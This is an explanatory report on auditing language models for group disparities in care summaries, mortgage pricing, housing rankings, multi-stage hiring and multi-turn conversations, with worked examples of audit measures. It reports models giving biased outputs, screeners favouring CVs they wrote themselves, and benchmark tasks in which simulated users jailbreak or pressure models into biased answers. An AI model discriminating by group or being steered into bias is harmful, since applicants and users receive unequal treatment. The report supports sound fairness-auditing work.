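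Two sentiment measures rated Gemma's summaries as more negative for men. Because care depends on need, a more negative summary could help a man get more support, so these scores could easily be mistaken for evidence of bias against men. Rickman discarded a third sentiment measure because it scored the original records differently when only the gender changed.

Both newer models are small and date from 2024. Llama 3 may also have had an advantage because it prepared the texts it later summarised. Rickman argues that Gemma's summaries could lead to less or slower care for women, but the study did not measure the care anyone received.

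To find out, a local authority would have to compare people with similar needs. Suppose women and men both receive an average of 10 hours of care a week:

| | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| High need | 50% of women, 14 hours each | 25% of men, 16 hours each |
| Low need | 50% of women, 6 hours each | 75% of men, 8 hours each |
| Average | 10 hours | 10 hours |

Women get two hours less at each level of need. The need-adjusted gap averages these differences:

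need-adjusted gap = sum over need levels of (share of all people at that level) × (women's average hours − men's average hours)

The gap adjusted for need is −2 hours here, while the unadjusted gap is zero. The assessment of need must come from someone who has met the person and has not read the model's summary. Otherwise, a summary that understated a woman's condition could also lower her recorded need, and the adjusted gap would disappear from the data.

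### Mortgage approvals, prices and reasons

For a mortgage, the equivalent of need is the ability to repay. In *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in LLMs*, Bowen, Stein and colleagues (2024) made six versions of each of 1,000 real US applications, one for each combination of two races and three credit scores. GPT-4 Turbo recommended whether to approve each loan and at what interest rate.

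Stating that an applicant was Black instead of white lowered the approval rate by 8.5 percentage points and raised the average interest rate by 0.35 points. A white applicant's credit score would have to fall by about 120 points to have the same effect on approval. The gaps were larger for riskier applicants. For a Black applicant with a credit score of 654 and an average-sized loan, the higher rate would add about $35,700 in interest over 30 years.

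The researchers found higher rates for Black applicants in all eight models they tested. One of these, the smaller Llama 3, approved every application, so an audit of approvals alone would have missed its disparity in rates.

Weaker signals of race had smaller effects. When race was implied by a name instead of stated, the gaps were 1.3 percentage points in approvals and 0.10 points in interest rates. Naming a city with a larger Black population raised interest rates by 0.06 points and had no clear effect on approvals.

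Bowen and colleagues also added the instruction "You should use no bias in making this decision" to each question. This eliminated the approval gap and reduced the interest gap from 0.35 to 0.14 points. An instruction to comply with fair lending laws removed only about 70% of the approval gap and 30% of the interest gap.

Agarwal, Wilson and colleagues (2026) found such instructions less effective in *Hidden in the Reasons*. They tested four small open-weight models on 8,373 applications from neighbourhoods with large minority populations. They also tested a version of each application with the neighbourhood details changed to those of a mostly white neighbourhood of similar income in the same metropolitan area. Llama 3.1 8B's denial rate was higher for the minority-neighbourhood versions, by 12 percentage points on average and by 20.6 points for Hispanic neighbourhoods in New York.

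Telling Llama 3.1 to ignore neighbourhood demographics cut its average gap to 5.6 points, but telling it to act as a fair lending examiner raised the gap to 14.1. A general instruction to be fair and comply with the law increased Qwen 2.5's gap from 4.1 to 6.8 points.

The two studies used different models, racial signals and prompts, so it is unclear why the instructions worked better in one than in the other. Agarwal and colleagues did not use the chat format their models were trained on, which may have weakened the instructions. Their prompts also contained no credit scores, so the models may have relied more on the neighbourhood. A lender should test such instructions on its own system before relying on them.

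A model can give different reasons for denying two versions of the same application. Mistral 7B denied the minority-neighbourhood and white-neighbourhood versions at almost the same rate. But when it denied both versions of an application from a Hispanic neighbourhood in New York, it gave "Other" as a reason for 51% of the minority-neighbourhood versions and 8% of the white-neighbourhood ones. An applicant cannot correct or dispute "Other", and US rules require lenders to give specific reasons. An audit should therefore compare reasons as well as decisions.

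Raw gaps in real lending are also a poor measure of discrimination. Agarwal and colleagues cite 2023 denial rates for conventional home purchase loans of 16.6% for Black applicants and 5.8% for non-Hispanic white applicants. *How Much Does Racial Bias Affect Mortgage Lending?*, from the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, finds that observable risk explains most of the racial gap in denials. It attributes some of the remaining 1 to 2 percentage points to risks missing from the data. Lenders and conventional software made these decisions, not language models.

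Repayment data can help show whether a higher interest rate reflects a higher risk. In a separate sample of approved loans, Bowen and colleagues found no significant difference between Black and white borrowers in how often they fell behind on payments. GPT-4 Turbo still suggested higher rates for Black borrowers when given their race, even after the researchers adjusted for credit quality. This is good evidence that the higher rates were unjustified for these borrowers. Because repayment data exist only for approved loans, they cannot show whether rejected applicants would have repaid, a problem called selective labels.

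### Ranking households for housing

When public help is scarce, the correct order for giving it out depends on policy. Many US communities use a questionnaire called the VI-SPDAT to put the most vulnerable homeless households first. Researchers have criticised it for bias and for oversimplifying people's needs, so a model that matches its scores follows the official rule but may still rank people unfairly.

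*Street-Level AI* (Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues, 2025) had two small models rank 1,584 households in St Louis. The models read the questionnaire answers of two households at a time and chose which should get longer-term housing. The researchers combined the choices into a ranking, then repeated the process. The table shows the rank correlations between runs, and between the models' rankings and the official scores.

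| Households | Llama 3 8B, between runs | DeepSeek 7B, between runs | Llama and official score | DeepSeek and official score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single adults | 0.25 | 0.48 | −0.18, −0.19 | 0.12, 0.07 |
| Families | 0.13 | 0.28 | −0.07, −0.20 | 0.22, 0.17 |
| Young people | 0.20 | 0.03 | −0.15, −0.16 | 0.06, 0.04 |

A family's place in the queue would have depended heavily on which run the agency used. Llama also tended to put households with high official priority lower. This is partly because the prompt mentioned need but did not include the scoring rules or an instruction to put the most vulnerable first. In a separate test, eight other models received only predictions of whether each household would become homeless again. Seven of them favoured the household with the lower risk, which is a defensible way to use scarce housing but the opposite of the local policy.

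The researchers also compared the rankings with caseworkers' decisions. In pairs of single adults where only one had received intensive housing help, the official score ranked the recipient higher 69% of the time, compared with about 62% for Llama, about 52% for DeepSeek and 50% for guessing. For families and young people, no ranking did better than 57%. The availability of suitable homes also affected who got help, so even a perfect ranking of need would not have matched every decision.

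An agency can check a model's consistency without any official score. Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Rank?*, counted how often a model's pairwise choices formed a cycle, with no consistent order, and used a standard measure:

coefficient of consistency = 1 − (number of cycles ÷ largest possible number of cycles)

Among 30 households there can be at most 1,120 cycles, so a model that produced 280 would score 0.75. The researchers tested three small models on housing and emergency data. On all four datasets, Llama 3 8B had the best coefficient but Qwen 2.5 7B had the best agreement between runs, so an agency should check both measures. More comparisons per household made rankings more stable, so some of the disagreement in the earlier study may be due to its limited sample of pairs.

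Consistency does not establish fairness. A model that always ranked disabled applicants last could get a perfect score on both measures.

### What to report in each domain

The main quantity below is the one that most closely measures the harm. The tester could use severity weights to combine the errors into one score, but only after reporting them separately.

| Domain | Main quantity, by group | Also report | Data needed |
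|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency triage | Share of urgent patients missed | Share of non-urgent patients given urgent care; unnecessary tests and procedures | Triage levels set by clinicians who have not seen the model's answer; later outcomes, including for patients sent home |
| Long-term care | Hours of care at the same level of need | Conditions left out of summaries; delay before care starts | Independent in-person assessments, original records, summaries and the care provided |
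| Mortgages | Approval and interest rate gaps at the same credit risk | Reasons for denial; repayment among approved borrowers | Full applications with credit scores, decisions, prices, reasons and repayment records |
| Homelessness services | Share of households with official priority that the model ranks too low to get help | Agreement between runs; cycles; help given to households without priority | Questionnaire answers, the written policy, available places, actual allocations and later housing outcomes |

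## Following a decision through several models and people

Most of the audits described so far tested one model at one step, but a job applicant usually goes through several: deciding to apply, producing a CV, getting past a screening model and convincing whoever makes the final choice. Small disparities at each step can add up to a large one, and two steps that each look fair can be unfair together.

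### Why passing every test is not enough

Suppose 1,000 people from each of two groups apply to a large employer, which selects in three stages.

| Stage | Group A remaining | Group B remaining | Impact ratio at this stage | Impact ratio so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CV screening | 500 | 460 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| Interview | 200 | 169 | 0.92 | 0.85 |
| Job offer | 100 | 78 | 0.92 | 0.78 |

Every stage is comfortably above the 0.8 warning level, but the whole process is below it. The overall ratio is the product of the stage ratios:

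0.92 × 0.92 × 0.92 ≈ 0.78

Multiplying the stage ratios gives the exact overall ratio as long as each one counts only the people who reached that stage and always compares B with A. A process with five stages would need a ratio of about 0.96 at each one to keep the overall ratio above 0.8. Disparities at different stages can cancel out, so a low ratio at one stage does not prove that the final result is unequal.

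Vendors often can't supply these ratios because they test their products separately on a standard set of applicants. Cynthia Dwork and Christina Ilvento showed in *Fairness Under Composition* (2018) that components that are fair in isolation don't necessarily make a fair system, and that seemingly unfair components can sometimes be combined into a fair one.

For example, an employer might use a skills test and a CV score, and half of each group might pass each one. In group A, the same people pass both, while in group B, passing one is unrelated to passing the other.

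| Rule | Selected from A | Selected from B |
|---|---|---|
| Skills test alone | 50% | 50% |
| CV score alone | 50% | 50% |
| Must pass both | 50% | 25% |
| Must pass at least one | 50% | 75% |

Both vendors could truthfully report an impact ratio of 1. The employer's own ratio would be 0.5 if it required applicants to pass both vendors' screens, and the advantage would switch to group B if it accepted a pass from either. Only someone with both vendors' results for the same applicants could find this out.

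### Who applies

An audit of a screening model misses people who don't apply because of the model, since they never appear in the employer's records. *Human–AI Evaluation and Gender Transparency* (Irlenbusch, Rau and Rilke, 2026) studied such people in an online experiment. Participants first did a paid task that measured how willing they were to compete. They then wrote a job application and decided whether to submit it under each of four arrangements: a human evaluator, a human advised by ChatGPT, ChatGPT advised by a human, and ChatGPT alone. Successful applicants earned a high payoff, while those who didn't apply took a safe alternative.

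Evaluation by ChatGPT alone reduced the application rate by 4.6 percentage points for women and 3.2 points for men, compared with human evaluation. Applications also fell when a human and ChatGPT shared the evaluation. Hiding the applicant's gender from the evaluators made no difference.

The gap between those two declines is small. If 60% of both men and women would have applied to a human, the ratio of women's to men's application rates under ChatGPT would be about 0.98. Which women stayed away matters more. The researchers had every application evaluated, including those participants chose not to submit. Women who disliked competition had the strongest evaluations of any subgroup when ChatGPT alone assessed them, yet they underestimated their chances and applied least often. An employer using ChatGPT would therefore have lost some of the candidates ChatGPT would have rated highest before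 screening began.

In *Does Artificial Intelligence Help or Hurt Gender Diversity?*, Avery, Leibbrandt and Vecci (2024) found the opposite effect on women in field experiments with real job seekers in the technology industry. Irlenbusch and colleagues write that the prospect of assessment by AI could more than double the share of women among the top applicants, largely because women expected AI to be more objective than a person. They add that applicants may also have been reacting to what the use of AI suggested about the employer.

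Both results could be right if women compare the model with the human evaluator they expect to face. In an industry with a reputation for bias, women may see a model as the safer option. An employer can't assume either effect, but it can vary what its job adverts say about assessment and count who applies.

### Who writes the CV

Many applicants now ask a language model to write or improve their CV, so a model can treat them differently both when it writes the CV and when it scores it. Armstrong, Liu and colleagues (2024) tested GPT-3.5 on both tasks, but in separate studies. *Automating inequality?* (PNAS, November 2026) connected the two by having models assess CVs that models had written.

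Bot Mutiny's *Study Finds Gender Bias in AI Resume Writing and Screening* (2026) describes a study of six models: Claude Opus 4.6, GPT 5.4, Grok 4.1, DeepSeek 3.2, Llama 3.3 70B and Mistral Large 3. The models wrote 35,280 CVs for 98 US occupations, with 60 CVs per model for each occupation. The researchers randomly assigned the applicant's gender in the prompts. Models then scored the CVs and suggested salaries.

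Antipov (2026), in *Топовые нейросети поймали на сексизме и занижении зарплат женщинам в ИТ*, reports that CVs written for women more often stressed friendliness, helping colleagues and taking on extra duties, which rarely lead to promotion. The researchers removed names, pronouns and other direct references to gender, then trained a classifier to guess which gender the model had been writing for. It was right 81% of the time, compared with about 50% for random guessing. An employer that hides names from its screener would therefore still leave much of the information about gender in the CVs.

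To separate bias in writing from bias in screening, the researchers also had models score the same CV with the gender label changed, which isolates the screener's bias. A complete comparison needs four combinations of text and label, as in this example with invented scores:

| | Labelled as a man | Labelled as a woman |
|---|---|---|
| Text written for a man | 80 | 79 |
| Text written for a woman | 79 | 77 |

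The total gap is 77 − 80, or −3 points, and it splits into two parts:

total gap = (77 − 79) + (79 − 80) = −2 from the label, −1 from the text

Starting from the man's text instead gives −1 from the label and −2 from the text. The two answers differ because the label lowers the score more when the text also fits the stereotype. An auditor can average them, which attributes 1.5 points to each source, but should separately report the extra point lost when the two are combined. Testing the screener only on CVs written for men would reveal a third of the total gap.

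Both sources contributed to the gaps in the PNAS study. Women's scores were about 2.7% lower than men's in occupations where women hold fewer than 10% of the jobs, and higher by about the same amount in occupations where they hold more than 80%. The average gap across all occupations was close to zero.

A simulation of hiring used these scores to select candidates. In the occupations with the fewest women, women were 4.8 percentage points less likely than men to pass the first screening. How serious this gap is depends on how many people pass. The impact ratio would be 0.76 if 20% of men passed and 0.90 if half did.

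The average is misleading because a woman applying for work as an electrician gains nothing from another woman's advantage in nursing. The average also depends on how much weight each occupation gets. If ten women apply in an occupation where women have a 5-point penalty and 90 apply where they have a 5-point advantage, the average woman has a 4-point advantage. Auditors could instead group occupations by their share of women and report each group's gap, since estimates for a single occupation and model would be noisy with only 60 CVs.

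Carlos Carrasco Farré of Toulouse Business School, commenting in SMC España's *El uso de la IA en procesos de selección reproduce desigualdades* (2026), suggests that these opposite gaps explain why earlier studies contradicted each other. They may explain some of the disagreement, but the models, the cues or the forced choice between two candidates must matter too, because Wang and colleagues found that every post-trained model favoured women on average across 177 occupations.

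*Generative AI and Labor Market Discrimination* (Elass, Gauthier and colleagues, 2024) reported earlier results from the same project. It found that models discriminated against women, more so when models wrote the CVs as well as screening them. The published study supports a narrower claim about gaps in particular occupations.

The suggested salaries did not balance out in the same way. When told the applicant's gender, models suggested 1.6% less for women on average, or about $79 a month on a salary of $5,000. The difference could reach about $186 in occupations with especially large pay gaps. When given a name instead of a gender, five of the six models still suggested less for women in those occupations, but GPT 5.4 suggested more.

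Real applicants might see smaller differences in their CVs than the study found, because they can give the model their actual work history. When the researchers supplied detailed education and experience, the writing became less stereotyped, but the bias in scoring remained. Asking the models to be gender-neutral changed very little. Carrasco Farré reports that asking them to favour women raised women's scores by more than 20%, which would replace a small bias with a much larger one.

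Neutral wording also may not help every woman. *Gender differences in resume language and gender gaps in salary expectations* cites evidence that women who apply for jobs held mostly by men are less likely to be hired if their cover letters sound less feminine. A change that improves a CV's score from a model could make a human reader less receptive, so researchers need to test the writing and the final decision together.

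### Who screens

A screener can also favour CVs because of which model wrote them. *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (Xu, Li and Jiang, 2025) uses 2,245 CVs that people wrote before generative AI became widespread. Seven models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3, produced new versions of these CVs. The researchers then tested whether each model, acting as the screener, preferred its own version.

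Most of the models strongly preferred their own versions to the human ones, even after Xu and colleagues controlled for content quality. This self-preference ranged from 67% to 82% for the major models. In simulated hiring for 24 occupations, applicants who used the same model as the employer were 23% to 60% more likely to be shortlisted than equally qualified applicants with human-written CVs. The impact ratio for applicants who wrote their own CVs was therefore between 0.63 and 0.81.

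Preferences between models were less consistent. DeepSeek-V3 favoured its own CVs over those from both Llama 3.3 70B and GPT-4o, but GPT-4o and Llama did not consistently favour their own over those from other models. With a screener like GPT-4o, whether an applicant uses a good model might matter more than which good model they use.

*Humanless Resources?*, by the charity Privacy International, reports a similar pattern in two commercial recruitment platforms, where generic AI-written CVs that lacked obvious information still scored higher than human-written ones. The preference is therefore less likely to exist only in laboratory prompts. However, a platform could favour polished text from any source, so the result is not evidence of self-preference in particular. The platforms also gave identical CVs different scores on different attempts, so testing a platform requires repeated runs.

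None of this is a disparity between demographic groups unless the groups differ in their use of models. If a is the shortlisting advantage from using the employer's model, and u is the share of a group that uses it, the impact ratio for women would be

(1 + a × u for women) ÷ (1 + a × u for men)

Il Sole 24 Ore's *Ai and skills* reports that 29% of women say they use generative AI, compared with 41% of men in the same jobs. If the same shares used the employer's model to write their CVs, the ratio would be 0.97 with an advantage of 23% and 0.94 with an advantage of 60%. These ratios probably overstate the effect of the gap in use, since some people who use AI at work use a different model or write their own CVs. But 0.94 is close to the stage ratio in the first example, and a screener that ignored gender would produce it. If 20% of one group and 80% of another used the model, the larger advantage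 would produce a ratio of 0.76.

A label-swap test would miss this disparity, so the auditor has to record how applicants wrote their CVs or create human-written and model-written versions of each one. Xu and colleagues reduced self-preference by 17% to 63% with two fixes. They told the screener to ignore where a CV came from, and combined its vote with those of smaller models that were worse at recognising their own writing.

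### Who decides

Employers often answer concerns about a biased screener by saying that a person makes the final decision. Kyra Wilson and colleagues tested this safeguard in *No Thoughts Just AI* (2025), in which 528 people chose candidates for 16 high-status and low-status occupations. Names and affinity group memberships signalled whether each candidate was white, Black, Hispanic or Asian. Participants saw either no recommendations, recommendations with no racial preference, or recommendations from a simulated AI system that favoured one group.

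Without recommendations, or with unbiased ones, people chose candidates of each race at equal rates. When the system favoured a group, people favoured it too, up to about 90% of the time. That is the highest figure across the conditions, not the usual rate at which people follow a model. The comparison between conditions is more informative, because people showed a racial preference only when the system did. The recommendations could influence people even when they thought them poor or unimportant.

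Surati, Bellini and Black (2026) point out in *Resume-ing Control* that this study did not include human resources professionals. Recruiters could be more independent because they have more experience and answer for their choices, or less independent because they have more applications to review.

A reviewer has to judge many cases independently of the model to remove its bias. Suppose a model recommends 60% of group A and 40% of an equally qualified group B, an impact ratio of 0.67. An unbiased reviewer follows the model in 90% of cases and judges the rest independently, choosing half of each group. The final selection rates are 59% and 41%, which raises the ratio only to 0.69. To reach 0.8, the reviewer would have to judge at least 44% of cases independently, and the employer would lose much of the time it hoped to save.

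Even that calculation assumes the reviewer sees every candidate. If the model sends the reviewer only a shortlist, even a careful reviewer cannot restore a candidate the model has removed.

Recruiters may also underestimate how much a model has shaped the decision. Surati and colleagues interviewed 22 US recruiters who had used generative AI in hiring. The recruiters believed they had the final say, but AI tools were defining job qualifications, creating interview rubrics and summarising interviews. A recruiter can reject a summary's conclusion and never learn what the summary omitted. These interviews cannot establish how common the problem is or whether it changed who got hired, but they show that an audit limited to the final recommendation could miss a model's earlier influence.

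How a CV was written can also affect how a human reviewer judges it. Fortune (2026) describes an experiment in which reviewers knew that a CV had been made with the help of AI. They were 22% more likely to question the applicant's trustworthiness when the name was Emily than when it was James, and twice as likely to doubt her competence. A woman who used a model to get past the screener could then lose some of that advantage when a person reviews her CV. Some recruiters in Surati and colleagues' study also distrusted applications more because of AI and relied more on "vibe checks", which leave more room for personal bias.

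Relying on a model can reduce a disparity if the model is fairer than the person using it. In research by Avery and colleagues, human evaluators gave women lower scores than men when they could see names, but the gap closed when they also saw AI scores. Irlenbusch and colleagues cite a study in which managers who overruled recommendations from older automated hiring systems tended to hire less productive workers. Human review can therefore improve or worsen decisions, and an employer that relies on it as a safeguard needs to measure its effect.

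### Randomising each stage

An employer cannot tell from a gap in job offers alone which stage of hiring caused it. The employer could find out by randomly changing one feature of each stage, independently of the other stages, and following every applicant to the end of the process.

| Stage | What to randomise | What to measure by group |
|---|---|---|
| Applying | Whether the advert says that a person or a model will assess applications | Application rates, and the qualifications of those who apply |
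| Writing | Whether the CV is the applicant's own or a model's version of it | Differences in content, and later selection |
| Screening | The gender label, and whether the screener is the model that wrote the CV | Scores and shortlisting |
| Deciding | Whether the reviewer sees the model's recommendation | Final selections, and how often the reviewer departs from the model |

Two options at each of four stages give 16 combinations. The effect of the recommendation, for example, is the gap in final selections when reviewers see it minus the gap when they do not, averaged over the other settings. Comparing the combinations also shows whether stages interact, as they would if model-written CVs helped women with the screener but hurt them with reviewers.

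The hospital group receives too few applications to do all this with live decisions. If each of its 1,200 yearly applicants went through one combination and 20% got interviews, the group could estimate a stage's effect on the gap only to within about 9 percentage points. Estimating it to within 3 points would take about 11,000 applicants.

Testing the last three stages on copies of past applications could get more from the same data without affecting anyone's job prospects. One application can go through every combination, so differences between applicants don't affect the comparison. The analysis then has to treat all versions of an application as related. Each recruiter should see only one version of an application, since a second would reveal the purpose of the test. The first stage still needs real adverts, because past applications come only from people who had already decided to apply.

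If half the applicants in a pool have model-written CVs, they may take places from the other half, and the difference in outcomes between the halves will then exaggerate the effect of everyone using the model. The hospital group should therefore also include pools with no model-written CVs, pools with only model-written CVs, and pools in which the share of model-written CVs differs between applicant groups as it does among its real applicants.

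## Measuring disparities over a whole conversation

An auditor can send one CV through every stage of a hiring process because its text stays the same whatever a model does with it, but the text of a conversation depends on the model's replies. Someone who asks a model what salary to request reads the answer, then decides whether to push for more, change the subject or stop. If the model gives a different first answer to a different name, the rest of the conversation may differ too.

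This rules out the simplest test, which is to resend the messages from a stored chat with the user's name changed. Only the first answer gives a valid comparison, because the user's later messages respond to what the model said in the original chat. The user might, for example, thank the model for a figure it never suggested in the new run. OpenAI's study of user names avoided this problem by using only first messages, so it could not show how a difference develops over a conversation.

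### Two effects to measure

The turn-level effect is how much the user's identity changes one answer when the conversation so far is the same. The trajectory effect is how much the final result differs between two conversations that begin with the same request from users of different identities and can then diverge.

turn-level effect at turn t = average of [Yₜ(a, h) − Yₜ(b, h)]

trajectory effect = average of [Z(a) − Z(b)]

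Here a and b are the two identities, h is the conversation so far, Yₜ is the quantity measured in the answer at turn t, and Z is the result when the conversation ends. Both measures are averages over many scenarios and repeated runs, because a model can answer the same message in different ways.

Suppose Anna and James have the same experience and the same job offer. The model suggests that Anna ask for $100,000 and James for $101,000. It also advises James that a competing offer would strengthen his position, and Anna that she could ask about flexible hours. James replies that he has a competing offer, and the model raises his figure to $104,000. Anna also has a competing offer, but she asks about flexible hours instead, and her figure stays at $100,000. The gap between their figures has grown from $1,000 to $4,000.

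An auditor can find out where the other $3,000 came from by giving the model each finished conversation once under each name and asking for the final figure each time.

| | Under James's name | Under Anna's name |
|---|---|---|
| James's conversation | $104,000 | $103,000 |
| Anna's conversation | $101,000 | $100,000 |

Changing the name moves the figure by $1,000, whichever conversation the model reads, compared with $3,000 for changing the conversation. An auditor who measured only turn-level effects would report a steady gap of $1,000 and miss the other $3,000 of the $4,000 difference.

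Gaps can also shrink, for example if Anna asks whether the figure is low for her field and the model corrects it. An auditor also cannot add up the turn-level effects to get the trajectory effect, because four answers that each put Anna's target $1,000 lower leave her $1,000 behind, not $4,000.

The salary example is invented, but its first step is realistic. In *AI Advice Reinforces Traditional Gender Roles*, Born, Curhan and Bowles (2026) sent 80,000 requests for negotiation advice to four models, varying only the candidate's name and pronouns. All four recommended higher salaries for men. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the largest gap, at $15,915, and Llama 3.3 70B the smallest, at $1,594. When ranking 25 things to negotiate, the models also gave remote work and parental leave higher priority for women, and stock options and salary increases higher priority for men.

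Those priorities could plausibly influence what users ask next, with men bringing up pay again more often than women. But the study sent each request as a separate query with no follow-up, so it measured only first answers. Born and colleagues say that establishing later effects would require behavioural and longitudinal evidence.

### Scripted conversations in FairMT-Bench

Most tests of bias over several turns have scored text. *FairMT-Bench* (Fan, Chen and colleagues, 2024) contains about 10,000 conversations built from existing collections of stereotypes and toxic statements. Each conversation has five prewritten user messages and belongs to one of six tasks.

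| Task | What makes it difficult |
|---|---|
| Anaphora ellipsis | Later messages refer to a group only by a pronoun |
| Scattered questions | The parts of a stereotype are in separate messages |
| Jailbreak tips | The user tries to mislead the model into a biased answer |
| Interference from misinformation | Earlier messages contain biased claims |
| Negative feedback | The user keeps objecting to fair answers |
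| Fixed format | An answer format carries over from harmless questions to a biased one |

Several of these tasks are adversarial, since the user is trying to get a biased answer. They test how well a model resists these attempts and provide little evidence of how often ordinary users encounter bias.

The model under test answers each message and can see its own earlier answers. GPT-4 then reads the whole conversation, along with the biased statement it is based on, and judges whether the last answer is biased. The score is the share of conversations that end with a biased answer. Fan and colleagues checked these judgements with human annotators and Llama Guard 3, a model that classifies unsafe content.

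The first tests covered six models: two sizes of Llama 2, Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B, Gemma 7B and ChatGPT-3.5. Average scores for stereotypes ranged from 11% for Gemma to 22% for Llama 3.1. The task often mattered more than the model. For example, Mistral's last answer was biased in 5% of the pronoun conversations and 58% of those with misinformation.

All six models gave more biased answers as the conversations went on, except in the scattered-questions task. Fan and colleagues think this task differs because its third message subtly invites a biased answer, while later ones are explicit enough for the models to refuse.

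If the wording of one message can reverse the trend, the wording of the others may have produced it. Biased answers increased sharply at the last message, where the scripts tend to put the most pointed request. Two of the tasks have no turn-by-turn results, because their early messages either require no answer or have nothing to do with bias. The task-level evidence for the rise therefore comes from only three of the six tasks.

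A second comparison is more informative because it keeps the last message the same. The researchers sent that message alone and at the end of the full conversation, then compared the answers. Every model except Gemma was more biased with the conversation, typically by 5 to 10 percentage points for stereotypes. But the conversation clearly increased bias in only three of the six tasks: anaphora ellipsis, scattered questions and jailbreak tips. In the other three, the scores were similar or slightly lower. Some of the increase is built into the anaphora ellipsis task, because the model can't tell which group "they" refers to without the earlier messages.

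*Fairness Evaluation and Inference Level Mitigation in LLMs* (Nadeem, Dras and Naseem, 2025) also reports more bias in later turns, but it uses conversations from FairMT-Bench, so this is not independent confirmation. The paper contributes a method that separates internal activity linked to the current message from activity carried over from earlier ones.

FairMT-1K is a shorter version of the benchmark. Its scores range from 25% to 83% across 15 models because it contains the conversations that the original six models most often failed, so the scores do not estimate how common bias is. The comparison is also unfair to those six models, since their mistakes determined which conversations went into the test.

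### When the user reacts to the answers

In *DyMT-ESB* (Hida, Kaneko and colleagues, 2026), GPT-4o mini plays the user and writes each message in response to the conversation so far. It is instructed to steer the conversation towards a given stereotype without stating it outright. It also judges every answer for bias. The researchers tested six models with 240 stereotypes, then extended the conversations from five turns to ten.

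The share of biased answers rose and fell during these conversations. Between 5% and 10% of conversations had a biased answer, then an unbiased one, then another biased one. Across the six models, 8% to 11% of conversations had their first biased answer between turns six and ten.

These late cases are a good reason to run longer tests, but they do not show that models get worse over time. If a model had a 4% chance of giving a biased answer at each turn, independent of earlier turns, 18% of its conversations would include one by turn five and 34% by turn ten, even though the rate per turn stayed the same. An auditor should therefore report the rate at each turn as well as the cumulative share of conversations with a biased answer.

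The conversations were also more coherent than those in FairMT-Bench, with average ratings of 4.6 to 5.0 out of 5 for the six models, compared with 3.0 to 3.5. The models' relative bias scores changed too. Olmo 3 7B had a relatively high score on the scripted test and a lower one in these conversations, while Gemma 3 12B did comparatively worse in these conversations. Hida and colleagues caution that the two tests differ in other ways, so reacting to the models' answers may not explain the different results.

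None of the models is close to the strongest now available, and all are small except Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, whose size Google has not published. As in FairMT-Bench, the outcome is whether a text is biased. This measure could miss a polite, unbiased conversation that still leaves the user with a lower salary target.

### Scripted users, simulated users and people

Simulated users can cheaply produce thousands of free-form conversations, but the results are useful only if the simulators behave enough like people. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* using τ-bench, a set of customer service tasks in which an AI agent handles orders, returns and flight bookings. They had 451 people play the customer in 165 tasks, then gave the same tasks to 31 simulators.

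The simulators made the tasks too easy for the agent, which completed 63.6% of them with people and up to 77.8% with simulators. The simulators tended to provide all the details at once, stayed polite and rarely pushed back. The GPT-4o simulator was polite in 49% of its messages, compared with 15% for people, and only 1% of its messages were short, compared with 29% for people. Prompting one simulator to act more like the people in the study improved some aspects of its behaviour, but its overall similarity score fell from 70.9 to 64.6.

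For a fairness audit, it matters more whether simulators represent some groups less accurately than others. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) recruited people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria for 18 of the τ-bench shopping tasks. Among US participants, they compared white speakers of Standard American English with Black speakers of African American Vernacular English (AAVE). They also calculated calibration error, the average gap between the agent's success with people and its success with simulated users on tasks of similar difficulty.

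| US participants | Tasks completed | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Standard American English | 50.6% | 11.7 points |
| AAVE | 39.4% | 20.3 points |

The simulated user had no dialect group, so a benchmark that relied on it would have missed the 11-point gap in completed tasks. On the full set of shopping tasks, changing only the model that played the customer raised the success rate from 67.0% to 75.9%, a difference nearly as large as that gap.

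This measures allocation more directly than a score for biased text does, because the outcome is whether a customer gets a return or an exchange. However, the researchers could not randomly assign race or dialect, and the two varied together. The gap remained after they adjusted for age, education and experience with AI, but other differences could still contribute to it. The gap was widest among people aged 55 and over, at 19 points, although that group included only 22 AAVE speakers. Differences between countries were not statistically significant. The agent was GPT-4o, and a newer one might perform better.

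Giving the simulator a demographic profile, such as "a 60-year-old Black woman", is an obvious remedy but could make the audit worse. *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (2026) notes that prompt-based simulators struggle to keep to an assigned goal or profile. A simulator that does keep to its profile may act out its own stereotypes. If it plays women as less assertive, the simulated women will end up with lower salaries even if the assistant treats everyone alike.

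The choice of user therefore depends on the question. An auditor can isolate the assistant's contribution only if the users in both conversations would react in the same way to the same answer. Actual women and men may react differently, so an auditor who wants to learn what happens to them needs to include them as users.

| User | Best use | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Scripted | Turn-level effects, because every model gets the same messages | The user ignores the answers, and the script can create a trend |
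| Simulated | Trajectory effects across many scenarios | The user is too cooperative, represents some groups badly and may add its own bias |
| Recruited person | Checking whether a simulated result holds for people | Samples are small, people are playing a role, and real groups differ in more than identity |

Giving participants something to gain can make role-play more realistic. In *LLM Information Fiduciaries Improve Negotiation Outcomes* (Yang and Nyarko, 2026), 344 people negotiated the sale of a web domain and were told that a bonus depended on how good the final deal was for them. In half of the experiment, GPT-4.1 then interviewed each side privately and proposed a revised deal, which both sides accepted 87% of the time. The study was about mediation, not discrimination, but an auditor could use the same design to measure a trajectory effect by randomly varying the names the mediator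 sees and comparing the final deals.

### Memory across sessions

Many assistants now keep information about a user between conversations, so a difference that arises in one conversation can persist in later ones. Most evidence on group differences comes from a simpler test, in which researchers write a user profile and add it to the prompt.

Fang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *The Personalization Trap*, did this with 15 models and a test of emotional understanding. A typical question asks what someone is most likely to feel after an unexpected promotion. The questions are about other people, so the user's background should not affect the answers. The researchers removed nine questions for which annotators thought it might. They made an advantaged and a disadvantaged version of each of 30 user profiles, varying details such as family background, connections and wealth.

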